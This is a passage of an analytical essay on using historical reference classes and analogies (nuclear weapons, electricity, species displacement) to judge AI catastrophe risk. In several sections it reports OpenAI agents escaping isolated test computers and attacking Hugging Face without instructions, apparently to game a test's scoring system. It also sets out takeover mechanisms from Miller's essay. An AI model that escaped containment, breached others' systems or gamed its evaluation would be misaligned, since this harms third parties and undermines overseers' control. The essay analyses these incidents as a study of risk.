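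He also had to convert the timescale of human expansion, which took thousands of years, to a few decades of AGI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AGI would act at the speed of a biological species, and so cause essentially no extinctions in fifty years. He gave the other half to measuring time by the number of computations, in which case an AGI could get through the equivalent of human prehistory in those fifty years.

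Freitas-Groff uses a Beta prior of 0.5 and 0.5 for the class of earlier inventions. In one method, he went through a list of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story of extinction. This gives a risk of 0.61 percent, equivalent to counting about 81 inventions. In another, he estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past. This gives 6.33 percent, equivalent to counting about 7 inventions. He expects estimates from this class to be too high, because the prior starts at 50 percent and ignores people's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

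Product defects raise the average too, with little justification. The highest figure in that class is the share of American car models recalled within fifty years, and almost no recall involves harm remotely comparable to human extinction. Freitas-Groff also finds the class uninformative.

Including known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, lowers the figure. Scientists can estimate how often these occur from physical evidence or past attacks. He suspects that these estimates are too low as a guide to AI, because an asteroid has no aims and it is difficult to kill everyone by accident. However, scientists have confirmed that these threats could be deadly enough to cause extinction, and nobody has confirmed this for AGI.

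The way he averages the estimates affects the result as much as any of the classes does. The arithmetic mean of 10 percent and 0.001 percent is about 5 percent, and the lower estimate makes almost no difference to it. Their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 0.1 percent. Over all his classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75 percent and the geometric mean is 0.03 percent, more than a hundred times smaller. In the row for AI systems to date, he gives a geometric mean larger than the highest figure, which is impossible. He says no distribution he tried fits that data anyway.

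His estimates of how much of the world's resources AGI would control are much higher, from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent, mainly because of two classes that play little or no part in the extinction estimate. In the first, governments and companies count as superhuman agents made of many people, and they control a large share of the world's wealth. The second extends current trends in automation, which suggest that machines could do between a third and two-thirds of the economy's work in fifty years. But a factory's owner still decides what to do with the goods after robots have taken over the assembly line, so this class is better evidence of the size of AI's economic role than of who will be in charge.

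Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that a collection of classes shows which comparisons a high or low estimate depends on. That seems right, and it is probably the most useful result of the exercise. All the averages are far below even odds of extinction, so a person who thinks extinction is likely has to rely on the comparison with humans and mammoths, or on arguments about how AI works. Putting the risk below one in 10,000 requires explaining why AI should be compared mainly with asteroids. Freitas-Groff doesn't treat the numbers as final and encourages readers to adjust them.

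### Whether survivors can trust a clean record

In these calculations, a clean record counts as evidence of safety. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that it may be much weaker evidence than it seems, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back on it. This bias, called observation selection, hides catastrophes in a part of the past that they named the "anthropic shadow".

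Suppose intelligent life could develop on a thousand planets. Each has a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and an eruption prevents intelligent life nine times in ten. Eruptions happen on 500 planets, and intelligent life still develops on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with intelligent life, and only 50 of these, or 9 percent, had an eruption. A scientist who pooled the records of all 550 would estimate the chance of an eruption at 9 percent instead of 50.

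The effect gets stronger as the event gets deadlier. If life never recovered from an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its record, no matter how common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Applied to inventions that might cause extinction, their argument would make the count of 81 harmless cases worthless as evidence. People could only ever have counted harmless cases, so the estimate should stay at the prior's 50 percent.

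The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that unobservable histories don't bias estimates of risk in the way that looking only at survivors normally does. Someone who studies only successful companies to learn how risky business is will underestimate the risk, because the failed ones are missing from the list. But people on Earth didn't pick their planet from a list of survivors. They know that this planet survived, which was more likely if catastrophes are rare.

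The example of the planets can show how much this matters. Suppose a scientist thinks the chance of an eruption is either 5 percent or 50 percent, and considers the two equally likely. She then discovers that her planet has never had an eruption.

- If her existence counts as evidence, she compares all the planets. Out of a thousand, 950 would have escaped an eruption at the lower risk and 500 at the higher one. The probability of the higher risk falls from 50 percent to 34 percent (500 out of 1,450).
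- If she takes her existence for granted, she compares only inhabited planets. A clean record is then almost as common at the higher risk (500 out of 550) as at the lower one (950 out of 955), and the probability falls only to 48 percent.

John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the first calculation. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. His survival is strong evidence that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death. Opponents of this calculation reply that if the universe contains enough planets, someone was bound to be alive to ask the question at either level of risk. Philosophers still disagree about what a person should infer from being one of the people alive to ask it.

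The dispute matters less than it might seem for most technological risks. Freitas-Groff notes that selection mainly affects long-standing threats, and that nuclear, biological and other man-made threats are too recent for it to have had much effect. Selection also can't explain why a disaster with many survivors is missing from the record, since even a nuclear war that killed a billion people would have left many others to record it.

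### How long a peace has to last

A clean record can also mislead when there are many witnesses, if rare, enormous events cause most of the harm. War is the best-studied example. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that almost every kind of violence has declined. Battle deaths fell from almost 300 a year per 100,000 people worldwide during the Second World War to less than one in the early 2000s, and the most powerful states have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. Pinker attributed the decline to factors such as trade, democracy and a growing revulsion against war.

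The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, doubted that there was any trend in the numbers. They collected more than 500 conflicts from the past two thousand years and found that the death tolls are heavy-tailed. In such data, the observed average is usually lower than the true one. Suppose a hazard kills one person a year in a country, except that once in two hundred years it kills a thousand. The true average is about six deaths a year. But 78 percent of fifty-year periods (0.995^50) contain no such disaster, and someone who lived through one of those periods would estimate the average at one. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average for war is at least three times the observed one. Wars that kill more than ten million people are also more than a century apart on average, so seven decades without one were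 not unusual.

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked how long the peace would have to last before it counted as a trend. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the chance of a war killing more than x soldiers is roughly:

(7,000 / x)^0.53

By this formula, wars with ten times as many deaths are only about 3.4 times rarer, almost the same pattern that Wheatley and colleagues found in the cost of nuclear accidents. Clauset then simulated histories in which the average rate of wars of each size stayed constant, and periods as calm as the one since 1945 came up quite often. In reality, large wars began about every three years between 1914 and 1939 and about every thirteen years from 1940 on, but both the violent period and the calm after it could be chance. He estimated that the calm would have to last another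 100 to 140 years before a statistician could rule out chance.

That finding reflects how little the data can show, but people sometimes misread it as proof that nothing has changed. A test that needs two centuries of peace to detect an improvement would miss most real ones. Other methods give different answers. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård allowed for a change at an unknown date and reported evidence in 2020 that wars became less deadly after the mid-1960s. The choice of measure also matters. Clauset counts the number of deaths, while Pinker counts deaths as a share of the world's population. That share falls as the population grows, even if wars kill as many people as before.

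Pinker has replied that he discussed heavy tails in his book and never claimed that a great war had become impossible. Besides the quiet period, he points out that states have largely stopped conquering one another's territory and that several kinds of violence fell together. This is a fair defence, because evidence about causes can support a trend that the death tolls are too few to establish. But his case then depends on those explanations, which can stop applying. In 2022, organised violence killed more people than in any year since the Rwandan genocide, mostly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine.

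The same reasoning shows how much we can infer from the long absence of nuclear war, which Mueller treats as a reason for calm. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, so the record covers 77 years. The table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would be at several constant levels of risk.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of a war in the next 50 years |
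|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 2% | 21% | 64% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |

The record is strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was nearly certain, which Morgenthau held in 1979. It is barely enough to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, though these imply very different chances of war over fifty years. Near misses help somewhat, because they show how often events went part of the way to war. The figures in the table also depend on the risk being the same every year, which it surely wasn't. The week of the Cuban crisis was far more dangerous than most of the 1990s, and an average over both is a poor guide to a decade in which the treaties limiting the largest arsenals have expired.

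## Whether AI belongs with earlier technologies

We can learn about AI from eighty years without nuclear war only if AI resembles nuclear weapons, and many people deny that it does. Some compare AI with electricity, others compare it with the arrival of humans among less clever animals, and others say no comparison works. Five features matter most in judging these claims, because they affected how well people learned from earlier technologies: how fast the technology spreads, who controls it, how visible its harm is, whether people can correct their mistakes, and whether it acts on its own. For example, CFCs were easier to restrict than most products because only a few companies made them, and leaded petrol stayed on sale partly because its harm was hard to see.

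### AI as the next electricity

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known argument that AI belongs with earlier technologies. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

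They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new capability has to pass through four stages. A company develops the capability, then builds a product around it. Individuals learn to use the product, and finally organisations and laws change to take advantage of it. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with programming. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. Each stage can move only so fast, and faster progress in the first does little to speed up the last.

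Their evidence is mostly that people make little use of the AI they already have. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 follow-up, summarizes this as "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, yet almost a year after it released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

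Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the effects will be harmless or easy to predict. They point out that the election manipulation many people expected from AI has not happened, while the mental harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right that AI is a normal technology, that class includes leaded petrol as well as the airliner. Leaded petrol was a product that people controlled, and they had half a century to correct the mistake. When a technology spreads slowly, people have time to learn, but they may not use that time.

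### Checking the argument against 2026

The economy has behaved roughly as they expected. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they cite the journalist Derek Thompson's findings that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. National averages could still hide losses among some groups, such as young people looking for a first job. These figures are also weak evidence against a sudden transformation, because most people who predict one expect it later.

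Capability has advanced faster. In the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They found the claim misleading because the prompt was many thousands of lines long and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted the growing evidence that agents can do certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. This fits their theory, which allows for rapid progress in the first stage.

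A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that they may be right about diffusion but argues that diffusion is the wrong test. If hospitals and law firms adopt AI slowly, we learn about those institutions but very little about what AI will eventually be able to do. The reply also argues that search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, are a better comparison for AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues more simply that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects a gradual path over the next few decades to systems that can replace people in much of what they do.

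These objections are partly about wording, but safety is a more serious problem for the argument. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on building defences throughout society. They have also said that someone could consistently accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety.

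The breach of Hugging Face is harder to fit into their framework. The guide claims that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society should concentrate on deployment. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company during internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could call such a test a kind of deployment, but the customers, regulators and courts that are supposed to slow deployment had no part in it. They also argue that the most important limits on an AI system should be outside it, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. OpenAI's isolated computers were such a limit, and the agents got past them, although a better-built barrier might have held.

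In a footnote, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this, a view that is difficult to maintain now. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and in his September essay Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". However, people still direct the work, and both statements come from a company describing its own product.

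One of their forecasts also looks weaker now. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, partly because they thought human forecasters were already close to the limit. In the British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed opinions on policy more than elite debaters did. This shows that trained people were not close to the limit of persuasion in general, though it doesn't strictly refute the forecast, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests rather than to change their minds about a policy.

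Their advice may be sound even if some of the predictions are wrong. They want governments to avoid "extraordinary" measures, such as restrictions that anticipate unproven harms, burden companies that have done nothing wrong, or bypass normal lawmaking. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that this argument doesn't apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

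### Nuclear weapons

Kapoor and Narayanan think nuclear weapons are a bad comparison for AI. Countries could limit the spread of the bomb, with great effort, because it requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no equivalent material, and they expect rival states to match the leading systems within months.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the peace researcher Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to these works, both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. But governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima also showed everyone what the bomb could do, and no event has produced similar agreement about AI.

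Some of these researchers propose controlling advanced computer chips the way governments control uranium, since chips are physical objects and come from a few suppliers. But chips don't give off radiation that inspectors can detect. And if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, others can copy and run the model without the chips needed to train it. Mauricio Baker, one of the reviewed authors, is more hopeful. He studied how countries verified nuclear treaties and concluded that verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

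Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear launch kills directly, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Her distinction holds for released models, but the Hugging Face breach required neither a release nor a malicious user.

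Some people use the nuclear comparison to argue for speed rather than caution. Gibbons reports that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary called the current race "Manhattan Project 2".

Hatz argues that nuclear history can help even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted into a proposal in which no country tries to dominate the world with AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. It also provides warnings. Because Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, Toby Ord concluded that developers shouldn't leave safety work until the last moment, trusting secrecy to keep their rivals behind. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals for AI seem less absurd, because statesmen once seriously discussed plans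 as radical as Baruch's.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help Mueller. He can treat the long nuclear peace as a reason for calm about AI only if the two technologies are alike in whatever kept the peace. If deterrence kept it, it worked because each government expected to know who had attacked it, but when Hugging Face was attacked, it did not know at first who was responsible.

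### A more capable species

Because electricity and the bomb do nothing until someone uses them, some people compare AI with a living thing instead. They argue that humans dominate stronger animals because we are more intelligent, so a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would dominate us. This comparison raised Freitas-Groff's estimate of extinction risk more than any other did. If it holds, people would have almost no chance to correct a mistake, just as mammoths could not reverse the spread of humans.

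Critics say the comparison is circular because it depends on assuming that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, that more intelligence brings more power, and that AI will compete with us in pursuit of its own aims. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first two assumptions. They say intelligence isn't well defined across species, and that people get their power from tools, which now include AI. In their view, there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

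*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a person is plainly cleverer than a mouse, even though intelligence has many parts. It also objects that if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the people using it, then by definition AI can never overtake them. In chess, this definition would hide the fact that computers have overtaken people. The chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won by four to two and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then promoted teams of a person and a computer, but by about 2013, according to the paper, the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think few real-world tasks are like it.

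The critics have a stronger case on the third assumption. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, whereas companies train AI systems to do tasks, and can test those systems and switch them off. Such training might still produce systems that pursue their own aims and resist control. Whether it will is in dispute, and anyone who classes AI as a species or as a tool has already assumed an answer.

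How AI systems behave is better evidence than either label. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without instructions, which no ordinary tool does. But according to METR, they mainly aimed to fool a test's scoring system, which is still very different from an animal's drive to survive and spread. The public evidence so far supports the intermediate view that AI systems can choose harmful means by themselves while working on tasks that people set.

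### A precedent for each danger

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from AI, the economist James Miller lists thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and finds historical cases for each. He doesn't look for a single past case that resembles AI as a whole.

One danger is that a small, more capable group takes over a large society. Miller cites the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, and the East India Company, which began as a trading firm and came to have its own army, taxes and laws in much of India. He thinks an AI introduced to manage trade or logistics could gain control in a similar way. Another danger is that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek power. Revolutionaries with very different ideals have all hurried to control the police and the newspapers. Even a tumour, which has no intentions, redirects the body's blood supply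 and evades the immune system.

This method avoids much of the argument over whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb. It also counters the claim that these dangers are science fiction, because each mechanism has already done harm somewhere. But Miller chose his cases for their outcomes, as the "Late lessons" volumes did. He leaves out societies that fought off a stronger invader, such as Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian army in 1896 and stayed independent while Europeans took most of Africa. When a reader raised the problem, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have strengthened the essay.

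Without data on the cases where each mechanism failed, nobody can tell how often it succeeds. Suppose that AI could cause a disaster in thirteen independent ways. Miller's precedents fit a 5 percent chance for each way as well as they fit a 0.5 percent chance, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 49 percent (1 − 0.95^13) in the first case and about 6 percent in the second.

Some of the cases also had causes that might not apply to AI. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. An AI could perhaps recruit human allies, but that claim would need separate evidence.

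### Is "AI is different" a claim that evidence can test?

Other people hold that none of these precedents applies. *But AI is Different* (2026) objects that they use this claim to dismiss any reassuring fact from history. If someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. They also reply that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way around a shortage of computing power, which others expect to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

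According to the essay, this makes the claim "self-sealing", because no observation could count against it. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so it falls outside every set of past cases. The claim's supporters can assume that superintelligence is intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle and different in whatever way their argument needs. The essay offers this as an explanation for why people who know the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent.

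It adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so we should expect to do even worse at predicting a system that nobody has built. A comment under the essay, signed by a self-described AI agent called Luci, replies that if we understand too little to say that AI is different from earlier technologies, we can't say that it is relevantly similar either. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain, and also cautious because the possible harm is so large.

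That reply is right that putting AI in a class of past cases is a claim about what matters, just as taking it out is. Its conclusion about caution needs more support, because caution can also do great harm, as it did when Germany and Japan closed their reactors. Luci would have to compare the harm a particular precaution might prevent with the harm it might do.

It is fair to call the claim self-sealing when the people making it refuse to say what would change their minds. But some versions can be tested, such as the prediction that agents will keep finding ways around new defences. The later escapes by OpenAI's agents are evidence for that prediction, and a year without any escapes, while the agents became more capable, would be evidence against it.

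Fisher and Severini (2025) make a related historical criticism in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society largely because they hold different views of how technology has changed in the past, and that technical expertise can't settle this disagreement. People were predicting a complete break with the past before computers existed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that machines would inevitably bring about such a break, though nobody could yet predict how.

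Adams's failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who extends a curve to infinity. It counts less against what Fisher and Severini call the weak version of this view, which is only that AI will probably transform society if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible. They also warn that people who believe the change is inevitable will race to be first. If so, companies that misread history and conclude that nobody can slow down will have little reason to try, which could stop them from applying history's lessons.

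### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different claims.

The first claim is that AI is new in some respect. This is true of every invention, including CFCs, so it doesn't help us judge whether the past is a guide.

The second is that AI differs from earlier technologies in the respects that allowed people to learn from those technologies. The table compares AI with the main precedents on the five features.

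| | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Arrival of humans | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of spread** | Decades | Nine countries in about eighty years | Thousands of years | Overnight to users, much more slowly into how organisations work |
| **Who controls it** | Utilities and regulators | Governments | Not the other animals | Mainly a few companies, but anyone can run a published model |
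| **Visibility of harm** | Shocks and fires are obvious | Unmistakable | Other animals could not foresee it | Some obvious within days, some found months later in company records |
| **Chance to correct errors** | Good, one network at a time | Very poor after a nuclear attack | None after extinction | Good while a company runs the model, poor after it publishes the weights |
| **Acts on its own** | No | No | Yes | Partly |

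AI now shares more with aviation than pessimists suggest, including several features that helped airlines learn. Failures are frequent, people have survived them, and companies can change a model they run themselves. But a new model can replace the old one within months, so lessons about the old one may already be out of date.

The bigger difference, shown in the last row, is that OpenAI's agents searched for and found new ways out, which a redesigned booster joint doesn't do. The evidence therefore partly supports the second claim, and more strongly for agents than for chatbots.

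The third claim is that AI cannot be compared with anything, and nothing so far supports it. People who make this claim rarely stick to it, since many of them also compare AI with humans displacing other animals. If the claim were true, they also couldn't use history to warn people about AI or to reassure them.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, goes too far in the other direction by claiming that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that societies eventually learned to govern. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he says states and markets absorbed. But the societies that absorbed it were mainly those of the conquerors. Most of the people living in the Americas died in the following century or so, and their states were mostly destroyed.

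He also proposes useful tests, such as whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new systems create it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since OpenAI's monitoring seems to have improved after July but did not prevent the September escape.

AI's partial novelty also changes which past cases are worth studying. Some earlier hazards adapted to the defences against them. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and criminal hackers look for a new weakness when someone fixes the old one. Doctors and security engineers have never permanently solved either problem. They limit the damage by watching continuously and changing their defences, which is probably a better model for controlling AI agents than a single lasting fix.
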